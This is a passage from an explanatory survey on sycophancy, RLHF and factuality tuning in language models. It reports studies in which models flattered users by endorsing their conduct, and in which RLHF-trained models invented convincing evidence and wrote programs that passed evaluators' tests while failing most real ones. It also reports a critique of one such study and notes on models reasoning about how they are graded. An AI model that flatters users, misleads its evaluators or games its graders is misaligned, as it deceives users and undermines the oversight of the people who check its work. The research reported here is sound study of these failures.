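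The models endorsed users' actions about 49 percentage points more often than people did. In the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the underlying counts for 3,027 requests for personal advice. People endorsed the user's action in 39.1 per cent of the replies that took a clear position, while the models' rates ranged from 77 to 94 per cent and averaged 87.4. The gap is 48 points, and the models' average rate was more than twice the human rate. The published figure of 49 may be the average of the results on the study's three datasets (48, 51 and 47), although one of those has no human baseline.

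These rates leave out most of the replies. GPT-4o sorted each reply into one of four classes, and the researchers kept only explicit endorsement and explicit disapproval, because human annotators couldn't reliably tell the other two apart. The table, calculated from the preprint's counts, includes the omitted replies.

| Reply to a request for advice | People | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
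| Explicitly endorses the user's action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly disapproves | 19% | 3% |
| Implicit, neutral or irrelevant (excluded) | 69% | 72% |
| Endorsements as a share of explicit replies | 39% | 87% |

On this fuller count, models endorsed the user's action about twice as often as people did and disapproved about one-sixth as often. Much of the large headline gap therefore comes from how rarely models criticise. Two of the models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, explicitly endorsed actions no more often than people did. The human replies came from columnists and from top-voted comments on Reddit, where strangers may be blunter than friends.

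The second dataset contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate of clearing the writer is zero by construction. The models cleared the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average, with a range from 18 per cent for Gemini to 79 per cent for Qwen, according to The Decoder. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would have cleared half the writers. The average is therefore weak evidence of favouritism unless we also know how often the same models blame writers whom the community cleared. When the models could answer freely, the average rose to 56 per cent.

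The third dataset consisted of 6,560 single sentences about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed the act in 47 per cent of replies that took a clear position. Rates ranged from 22 per cent for Qwen to 71 per cent for DeepSeek. This dataset has no human replies for comparison.

### How people rate an adviser who takes their side

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people, in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a single reply. The disputes came from Reddit posts in which the community had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had judged the writer not at fault. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed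 to regard the user's conduct as justified and the other to regard it as unjustified.

In the live chat, people who had talked to the validating version rated how right they were about one point higher on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25 per cent. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was half a point, or 10 per cent, lower. The effects were larger when participants only imagined the dispute, with increases of 62 and 43 per cent in feeling right. When participants wrote letters to the other person, half of those who had read a validating reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a critical one.

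Participants also preferred the validating model. In the live chat they rated its answers 0.46 points higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again for similar questions. Their trust was also higher, by 8 per cent for its competence and 9 per cent for its integrity. Cheng and colleagues found that similar shares of people spontaneously described the validating model (7 per cent) and the critical model (8 per cent) as objective or unbiased. Users evidently can't be relied on to notice when a model has been instructed to take their side.

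In a further test, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same text came from an AI system. Participants who were told a person wrote it trusted the writer more and rated the answer more highly, but the reply affected both groups' views of the dispute to the same degree. A warm, chatty style also made no difference to their judgement of the dispute.

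However, the study compared approval with condemnation. The critical version was instructed to see the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", though it stayed polite. Participants may therefore have preferred the validating version partly because they disliked being condemned, and they might have rated balanced advice just as highly or higher. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that, in practice, people often read neutral replies as approval.

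The researchers also argue that training on such ratings could make models more sycophantic and has probably done so already. The ratings are consistent with this, and even a modest difference in ratings can matter when β is small. But the researchers didn't train a model on the ratings. Each participant also saw only one of the two versions, as a ChatGPT user does when pressing a thumbs button, and people who saw both side by side might choose differently.

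Users' opinions may change with longer experience. The Decoder reports that Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found some that had undermined users' ability to make their own decisions, and that users had initially rated such conversations positively. If opinions do change, ratings collected later could be a better training signal. OpenAI plans to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily for this reason.

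### Measurements since the update

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company collected responses to conversations resembling real use, scored each for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training GPT-5. The company believes this kind of training affects what a model writes more than changing the system prompt does.

| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed conversations (lower is better) | Change in real use, compared with GPT-4o |
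|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paying users |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 | not given |

The results from real use are more informative than OpenAI's tests on conversations similar to those used in training, since a model trained to lower a sycophancy score should do well on such tests. The real-use results come from a random sample of responses in early A/B tests, and OpenAI calls them preliminary. They are also relative changes, so they don't show how common sycophancy was before or after.

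Data from Cheng and colleagues suggest that the comparison depends heavily on the definition used. Among replies to requests for advice that took a clear position, GPT-5 endorsed the user's action 90.9 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 91.3 per cent. Across all replies to these requests, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the action about twice as often as GPT-4o (39 per cent against 19) because it took a position more often. GPT-5 did better on statements about harmful acts, where it gave explicit endorsements in about 4 per cent of all replies, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-4o. Cheng and colleagues used different prompts and a different version of GPT-4o from OpenAI, so their findings don't contradict OpenAI's, but they suggest that a model can improve greatly on its developer's measure and still side with users who ask for personal advice.

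OpenAI has since released several newer models, so the GPT-5 figures are more useful as a record of what the method achieved than as a description of ChatGPT today. In a note added in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and advises readers to weigh such results alongside evidence that models can recognise a test. The warning is about alignment tests in general, but it applies to any low sycophancy score measured on prepared conversations.

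### Evaluators with three minutes to check a story

Annotators have less reason than users to want a particular answer, but they can still misjudge which answers are correct. Sharma and colleagues had already found that crowd workers sometimes preferred a persuasive falsehood to a correction. Wen and colleagues asked whether ordinary RLHF would teach a model to exploit this weakness, even if nobody told it to put persuasion ahead of truth.

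The researchers used two tasks with known solutions. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, a model read a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, from the APPS dataset, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, of which there were 34 on average. The researchers started with 7-billion-parameter models that had already had supervised fine-tuning on the task, then trained them with PPO.

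The experiments used three training rewards. Two were reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question, and the other, a more general model, on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the programming reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests. This was a fair approximation of the judgments of the human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators, whereas full correctness correlated with them at only 0.49.

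For the main measurements, 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, including teachers, writers and editors, judged the arguments. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each question. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. Each task used 250 problems.

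| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three. With the general reward model, it fell from about 52 to about 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing between two options. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which problems it solved do not distort the comparison.

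With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. This is partly because Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection, which is an error when the answer is right. If about half the answers were right, the figures imply that evaluators also became roughly 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to reject a right answer, so training made the arguments less reliable for judging both right and wrong answers.

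The researchers checked two other possible explanations, a few gullible evaluators and a drop in effort. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, depending on the setting, so the result didn't depend on a few people. The evaluators also didn't put in less effort. They used the full three minutes in the reading task both before and after training, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

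The evaluators' comments help explain the change. Before RLHF, the reading model often invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards it was more consistent and invented more convincing evidence, in one case statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing. The trained programming model wrote denser code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of reading the program. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of those in the dataset. The program from the model before RLHF passed 58.3 per cent of the dataset's tests, but often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

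Probing, which uses a simple classifier like the one Papadatos and Freedman used to detect sycophancy, had previously separated good programs from deliberately sabotaged ones almost perfectly. On the models trained with RLHF, it was little better than guessing, so success at detecting planted deception may not carry over to errors that training produces by accident.

### Training on correctness instead

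Wen and colleagues repeated the training with correctness as the reward. The reading model earned a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. People then judged the results on 160 of the 250 problems.

Accuracy rose this time, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators also accepted wrong answers far less often than after training on imitated human judgement. In the reading task, the reward did not depend on the quality of the argument, so the explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often chose "not sure". In the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the answers were correct.

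A developer who looked only at approval would therefore have preferred the models that had become more persuasive over those that had become more accurate. The comparison also makes it unlikely that a fault in the reinforcement learning code kept accuracy from rising in the main experiment. It doesn't show that the other rewards could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Stories cut short

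Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reran Wen and colleagues' reading experiment with the general reward model. As before, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5 per cent of the time.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) trace the cause to the training code, which cut each story off so early that the model saw less than a tenth of an average one. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and in 86 to 88 per cent of cases it found too little information to settle the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could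 not check it against the story.

Under these conditions, a model can learn to pick a letter and defend it well, but it can hardly learn to pick the right one. This fits what the human evaluators saw. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the story. Few readers would have noticed the problem, though, because the list also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it.

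Chandna and colleagues then repaired the experiment. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy argue before giving its answer. The reward model's instructions also identified which quotations matched the story exactly. Accuracy now rose with reward during training, from 49 to 72 per cent, the opposite of the original result. Their appendix gives a rise from 36 to 70 per cent and describes an early dip while the model learned the required format.

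To find out how much the missing text mattered, the researchers kept the new model and format but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference between a model that learns to answer correctly and one that doesn't.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking, by which they mean a rising reward with falling accuracy, entirely to the missing information. But when they removed the information again in this last test, accuracy no longer fell, so the older model or the different format must have contributed to the original decline. Under Wen and colleagues' broader definition, in which the reward improves and correctness doesn't, a model that stays near chance while its reward rises is still reward hacking.

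### The reply and what remains of the finding

The original team replied that these features were part of the design. Real evaluators often can't check a long text in the time they have, and according to Chandna and colleagues, the first author explained that the judges in an earlier study of AI debate had not seen the full story either. The team added that widely used training software often shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to do the same. They still describe the behaviour as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about which behaviour counts as unintended.

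The defence of the reward model has some merit, because a company may well train on the verdicts of people who couldn't check the evidence. But the judges in the debate study had other help, and the evaluators in this experiment could consult the story for three minutes. The reward model therefore had less information than the people whose judgement it was supposed to imitate. Training the policy on questions that it mostly had no means of answering is harder to defend, and a developer who noticed this would normally treat it as a bug.

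People accepted more wrong answers from these particular models after training, even though they were trying to be accurate and had money at stake. The re-examination does not cast doubt on those measurements, but it weakens the claim that a standard, well-built RLHF process has this effect. For the reading task, a fairer conclusion is that training can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate when neither the model nor the reward has access to the evidence.

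Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's wrong answers also became more convincing. Greater accuracy might outweigh such an effect. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, so if approval of wrong answers had again risen from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent, the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would still have fallen from about 24 to 20 per cent. In the original experiment, that share rose from roughly 22 to 35 per cent.

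They also did not repeat the programming experiment or retrain with the task-specific reward model, which is missing the story too. They found that the code cut off the problem description in about 30 per cent of programming prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Still, most problem descriptions were complete and the reward came from running the program, so the programming result seems the stronger of the two. However, its reward was built to resemble human testing, not learned from human preferences.

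OpenAI warns that reinforcement learning can teach a model to trick fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, the company looks for cases where a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded, which it calls verbalised metagaming.

### Users, voters and paid evaluators

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and accept that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the experiment shows much about ordinary training on annotators' judgements, which they consider importantly different. The studies described here collected approval in quite different circumstances.

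| Who approves | Whose question is it? | What they judge | What they can check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users pressing a thumbs button | Their own | An answer they have received | Whatever they know or look up |
| Participants in the live chat of Cheng and colleagues | Their own, about their own conduct | A conversation of eight rounds | Their memory of the dispute |
| Chatbot Arena voters | Their own | Two answers side by side | Whatever they know or look up |
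| Reading evaluators of Wen and colleagues | Someone else's | One answer and an argument for it | The full story, for three minutes |

Users may approve of a wrong answer because they believe the mistake in their own prompt, or because they enjoy being told they are right. Paid evaluators with no stake in the answer often don't share the mistake and rarely have any wish to be told they are right, but a good argument can still persuade them that a wrong answer is correct. More time or better evidence should help them avoid this, but would help a user less if they want to hear that a quarrel was someone else's fault.

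The two groups overlap. The general reward model of Wen and colleagues was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, which come from users judging answers to their own prompts, and a company may combine such votes with paid annotations. A reward based on preferences can also improve accuracy. In the repaired reading experiment, a reward model trained on general human preferences raised accuracy by 23 points once it was given the story. The questions were about that story, and no user's opinion of themselves depended on the answers.

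## Using factual accuracy as the preference

Factuality tuning uses a fact-checking program to judge which of two answers is more accurate. The more accurate answer becomes the preferred one, and the model is then trained with DPO or reinforcement learning as usual.

### From claims to preference pairs

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so the checker works on one claim at a time. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split every biography into separate claims, for example that the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951. A scoring program estimated how likely each claim was to be true, and the biography's score was the average of these estimates.

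Ten biographies of one person make 45 possible pairs. The researchers dropped ties and, in each remaining pair, used the biography with the higher score as the chosen answer, however small the difference. This gave them up to 13,320 pairs without human labels, which would have been expensive because professional fact-checkers in earlier work took about nine minutes per biography. They trained on these pairs with ordinary DPO, and built a similar dataset from questions about 150 medical conditions. The checker is needed only during training, and the finished model answers without looking anything up.

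### What supplies the score

The most direct way to judge accuracy is to check claims against an external reference. Tian and colleagues used FActScore, a program in which a small language model checks whether the relevant Wikipedia article supports each claim. It can count a true claim as false because the article omits it, and it is of little use on topics without a good article. The small model also makes mistakes. Tian and colleagues also paid people to check answers against Wikipedia. These checkers confirmed that training had improved accuracy, but found a smaller gain for medical answers, from 66 to 84 per cent, where FActScore had measured a rise from 53 to 81.

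A model's own confidence can replace a reference text as the measure of factual accuracy. "Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality" used GPT-3.5 to turn each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers to it from a Llama model, and used the share of the most common answer as the score. This method works on any topic, but it also rewards consistent mistakes. If the model names Sydney as Australia's capital 19 times out of 20, that answer scores 0.95. A vague question can also lower the score for a fact the model knows. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might produce both "the cello" and "basketball", making the model look unsure of the instrument.

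A third option is to ask another language model to judge the accuracy of the whole answer from memory. This is simple and takes little computation, but a judge trained on similar text may share the answer's mistakes. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) rejected this method for long answers because even the best models could not assess them reliably.

### Early results

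The table gives the average number of claims in biographies of 59 people who were not in the training data. All the models are versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| Llama-2-Chat (trained with RLHF) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% |
| Factuality tuning, scored with Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |
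| Factuality tuning, scored by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |

Scoring with Wikipedia produced more true claims and fewer false ones than supervised fine-tuning alone. Scoring by confidence removed about as many false claims but lost some true ones. Confidence scoring did less well on medical questions, where it barely improved the older Llama 1 (from 63.0 to 64.2 per cent).

Each of these models did only one kind of task. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied how to make a general assistant more factual, and found that ordinary preference training contributed to factual errors. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with DPO on pairs chosen for how well the answers followed instructions. The new model beat its predecessor in 73 per cent of comparisons, but its average biography contained 3.5 more true claims and 8.2 more false ones. Training on factuality pairs alone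 reduced the errors, but the resulting model won only 41 per cent of comparisons with the model trained to follow instructions.

FLAME combines the two kinds of pair. A model first identifies the requests that call for facts, such as a brief history of coffee but not a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For each factual request, the researchers sampled four answers, checked their claims against retrieved documents, and paired the most accurate answer with the least accurate. They discarded a pair if its answers differed much in how well they followed the instruction. They also changed the supervised stage, replacing human answers to factual requests with the model's own. FLAME raised the factuality of biographies from 42.3 per cent under standard training to 47.9 per cent, though the biographies still contained more false claims than true ones. It also won 51 per cent of comparisons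 with standard training, so the extra accuracy did not reduce general quality.

### Swapping pairs that reward a falsehood

A developer can also correct the pairs in an existing dataset instead of building new ones. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, F-DPO. It labels every answer as factual or hallucinated (containing false or invented material). If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, it swaps them.

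F-DPO also adds a margin to the DPO loss:

loss = −ln σ(β × [log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected − λ × Δh])

Δh is 1 if the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated, and 0 if both have the same label, in which case the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. In the main experiments, λ is 100.

With β = 0.1, the weight on a pair in ordinary DPO starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.02 when the difference between the log-ratios reaches 40. With this margin, the weight starts at almost exactly 1 and is still 0.998 at that point. Training therefore keeps pushing the factual and hallucinated answers apart long after ordinary DPO would have nearly stopped. At λ = 50 the starting weight is 0.993, which may be why the researchers saw similar results for values between 50 and 100. Rafailov and colleagues had found that removing DPO's fading weight altogether could make text degenerate,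 but F-DPO raised helpfulness scores for all seven models on its own test set.

The data came from Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 pairs labelled by people and models. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer as factual or hallucinated under strict instructions that counted vague statements, unverifiable claims and missing critical facts as hallucination. To add more pairs with a clear contrast, the researchers had a language model insert two or three errors into correct answers while keeping them fluent and confident. Of the final 45,000 pairs, 20,000 had a factual answer preferred to a hallucinated one, 15,000 had two factual answers and 10,000 had two hallucinated ones.

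| Model | Hallucination rate before training | After standard DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than standard DPO in all of them, though it left Gemma-2-2B worse than before training. Both parts of the method helped Qwen2.5-14B. Swapping alone brought its rate to 3.6 per cent, the margin alone brought it to 3.2 per cent, and the two together brought it to 0.8 per cent.

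GPT-4o-mini, which had labelled the training data, also measured these rates. It scored each answer's factuality out of ten, and the hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below five. Qwen3-8B's fall from 42.4 to 8.4 per cent means that GPT-4o-mini scored far fewer answers below five, but it does not directly measure the share of false claims. Chaduvula and colleagues compared a sample of GPT-4o-mini's judgements with human annotators' and found a correlation of 0.8.

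However, the judge's factuality scores sometimes depended on more than factual accuracy. In one published example, the standard DPO model complied with a request for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, and the F-DPO model refused. GPT-4o-mini gave the first answer a factuality score of 1, mainly because it promoted illegal and unethical acts, and gave the refusal a 9. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from more refusals of harmful requests.

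### Combining two imperfect checkers

Ye and colleagues kept only the pairs of summaries on which two automatic measures agreed. One measure compares the meaning of the summary's sentences with the source document, and the other tests whether the document implies what the summary states. The two measures disagreed on 27 to 37 per cent of pairs.

The researchers evaluated the results with AlignScore, a measure they had not used for labelling. On news articles, DPO raised the score of BART, a small older model, from 61.9 to 86.6. Newer models had less room to improve. Llama 3.2 rose from 86.1 to 88.7, and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 82.5 to 83.2. Agreement between the measures mattered for the newer models. On Reddit posts, pairs labelled by the second measure alone lowered the DeepSeek model's score from 89.1 to 85.6, while pairs on which both measures agreed raised it to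 90.9.

The filter can't remove mistakes that both measures make. The scores test only whether a summary matches its source, so a faithful summary of a mistaken article would score well. When ChatGPT compared the summaries for overall quality, in seven of eight settings it preferred those from before the factuality training. Its reasons suggested that the trained models had left out details, which lowers the risk of error but makes a summary less informative.

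### The incentive to say less

Suppose answers are scored by the share of their claims that are true. An answer with eight true claims out of ten scores 0.8, and an answer with two claims, both true, scores 1.0, so the short answer becomes the chosen one. The reader gets two fewer false claims but also six fewer true ones. Whether this is better for the reader depends on how much harm an error does. If each false claim cancels the value of c true ones, the long answer is worth 8 − 2c and the short one 2, so the long answer is better whenever c is less than 3. The score favours the short answer whatever the value of c.

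Rewarding factual accuracy doesn't always make models say less. After Tian and colleagues tuned models with Wikipedia-based scores, the models' biographies contained more true claims than before. But Chen and colleagues found that models shortened their answers, and for their DPO comparison they accepted only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10 per cent.

Their main method was reinforcement learning with a reward designed to prevent such shortcuts. If an answer makes T claims and a web search supports F of them, then

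reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term rewards accuracy, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality. (This λ is unrelated to the one in F-DPO.) The extra 1 in the first term prevents division by zero, but it also penalises very short answers. In the example above, the long answer now scores 8/11, or 0.73, and the short one 2/3, or 0.67. The extra 1 makes less difference to longer answers, so nine true claims out of nine (0.90) still score higher than 20 out of 25 (0.77).

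The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of this reward. The table shows averages over six sets of questions, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred each model's answers to the original model's.

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
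| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding accuracy alone did not reduce the number of supported claims here, perhaps partly because of that extra 1, but the answers became less useful because the model padded them. An early version answered a question about who Leon Wildes was by identifying him as an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail as well encouraged more of this padding, which improved both accuracy and detail but lowered the win rate to 37 per cent.

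The relevance term largely solved this problem. The version that Chen and colleagues present as their main result does not reward detail, yet it made 23 per cent more supported claims than the original model and won slightly more than half of the comparisons. A small reward for detail added a few more supported claims with little downside, while a larger one made the model pad its answers again. The attempt therefore made answers more accurate without making them shorter or less helpful, mostly because of the reward for relevance.

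DPO reached almost the same accuracy (67.8 per cent) with a win rate of only 38 per cent. The researchers selected its pairs for accuracy and similar length without checking relevance, so this doesn't establish that reinforcement learning is better suited to the task. All the accuracy figures come from automatic checking, which followed the same general procedure in training and in the final test, though with different models. The researchers did no human evaluation because of its cost.

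*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares answers with a checklist of facts prepared in advance, and adds a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also applies the reward to the reasoning before the answer, using a language model to check each sentence against supplied evidence.

### Training on facts the model does not know

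Answers written with better information should be more accurate, and therefore better training material. Lin and colleagues tested this on biographies with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The model's claims were correct 39.1 per cent of the time without help and 55.4 per cent of the time when it could consult retrieved documents. They then used DPO to train the unaided model to prefer the biographies written with documents to its own.

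The trained model's accuracy fell to 23.5 per cent. It made about 11 more claims per biography than the original model but fewer true ones, and the number of false claims rose from 22.0 to 34.9. DPO on pairs of the model's own biographies, ranked by FActScore, instead raised accuracy to 41.6 per cent. Lin and colleagues think accuracy fell in the first case because the better-informed answers contained facts the model didn't know, so it learned to state unfamiliar details without the knowledge to get them right. The contrast between two writers may have made this worse, since DPO can carry a visible difference well beyond the training examples, as it did with bold headings. Here the difference may have been the amount of specific detail.

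In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of unknown facts in supervised fine-tuning. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S thousands of short questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts.

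The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, its accuracy on other questions fell, in a nearly linear pattern:

test accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of training examples that are known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that are unknown and learned)

The damage was greatest after long training on only facts that were new to the model. On test questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning, the model scored 95.6 per cent when the researchers stopped training early and 55.8 per cent when they continued until it had memorised the training data. It also got worse at kinds of question that were absent from the training data. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could make it worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model was learning to produce answers with no basis in what it had learned before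 fine-tuning.

Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm. The model did better overall when trained on facts it got right only some of the time than when trained on only the best-known facts. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) also reports that fine-tuning on well-known facts improves accuracy, while fine-tuning on poorly known ones makes a model miss questions it could otherwise answer. The harm may arise because models become more likely to give newly learned answers in unrelated contexts, an effect found in work reviewed by *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025).

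Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short answers and left preference training to future work. The biography experiment is closer to that case, but it didn't measure which facts the model knew.

DPO can also fail to teach the facts themselves. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) paired correct answers about obscure subjects with wrong answers that the model tended to give. DPO on these pairs lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PopQA, which includes many questions about little-known subjects, from 13.1 to 9.7 per cent. Adding ordinary next-token training on the correct answers raised accuracy to 37.7 per cent, compared with 30.0 for next-token training alone. This fits the earlier finding that DPO can make a rejected answer less likely without making the chosen one more likely. The correct answer to "What is Yungay the capital of?" began with a probability of about 10⁻³³, too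 low for any reasonable reward to make it common.

DPO alone raised accuracy on another dataset from 20.7 to 33.8 per cent, so it doesn't always fail in this way. Liu and colleagues appear to have tested their models on the questions used in training. Their results are therefore evidence that models can memorise rare facts, but don't establish whether the training made the models invent more facts about other subjects.

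### Whether the gains reach new topics

In their biography experiments, Tian and colleagues tested on new people but kept the task the same as in training. Chen and colleagues provide a harder test, because they trained on invented general questions, such as how a credit card calculates interest, and tested on six separate collections of prompts. Accuracy rose on all six, including biographies (from 25.9 to 47.1 per cent) and especially difficult prompts (from 22.2 to 54.8 per cent).

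F-DPO's gains were less consistent on other tests. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests, the hallucination rate fell in four models and rose in three. Qwen3-8B, which had improved most on the main test, rose from 1.7 to 3.0 per cent. The results were better on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and has a multiple-choice version that needs no judge. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy there rose from 50.0 to 58.5 per cent, whereas standard DPO lowered it to 47.2.

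Reinforcement learning can also improve the recall of individual facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports substantial gains on questions held out of training when a model answers without first writing out any reasoning. The method failed on SimpleQA, where the models' initial accuracy was close to zero, so they almost never produced a right answer to reward. The gains on held-out questions therefore seem to come from better use of knowledge that the model already has.

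Chen and colleagues give an example of this. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model invented a founder and stated that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist. After training, the model left out both claims and added the hospital's address, which it had evidently learned before this training.

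## Teaching a model to say it does not know

A model can make a long answer more accurate by leaving out doubtful claims, as the Llama model did with Bellevue Hospital. A short question such as "When was this person born?" gives it fewer options. It can name a date or say that it doesn't know, and its choice depends largely on how training scores right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

### How training distorts confidence

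Pretrained models tend to give well-calibrated probabilities to possible continuations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*). If raising or lowering a whole group of a model's probabilities would improve its predictions, that is an easy improvement that pretraining will usually make. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report as part of their evidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, cite the same report as evidence that models are overconfident after reinforcement learning.

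This can happen because, after training, the model's probabilities depend on the reward and β as well as on how often such answers are right. In the earlier example, the share of "Canberra" rose to 92 per cent although the model had learned nothing new about Australia.

Judges can also discourage a model from saying it does not know. Sharma and colleagues found that an authoritative tone was one of the qualities that made people more likely to prefer an answer. An AI judge may have a similar bias because of its instructions. In WildBench, language models grade replies to real requests, and their instructions assign 3 or 4 out of ten to a reply that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" may therefore score below an invented answer.

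Some loss of calibration is desirable, however. If a pretrained model has not learned someone's date of birth, it spreads its probability over many dates, and whichever one it writes is probably wrong. A model trained to decline the question no longer matches its pretraining text, but it is more truthful.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

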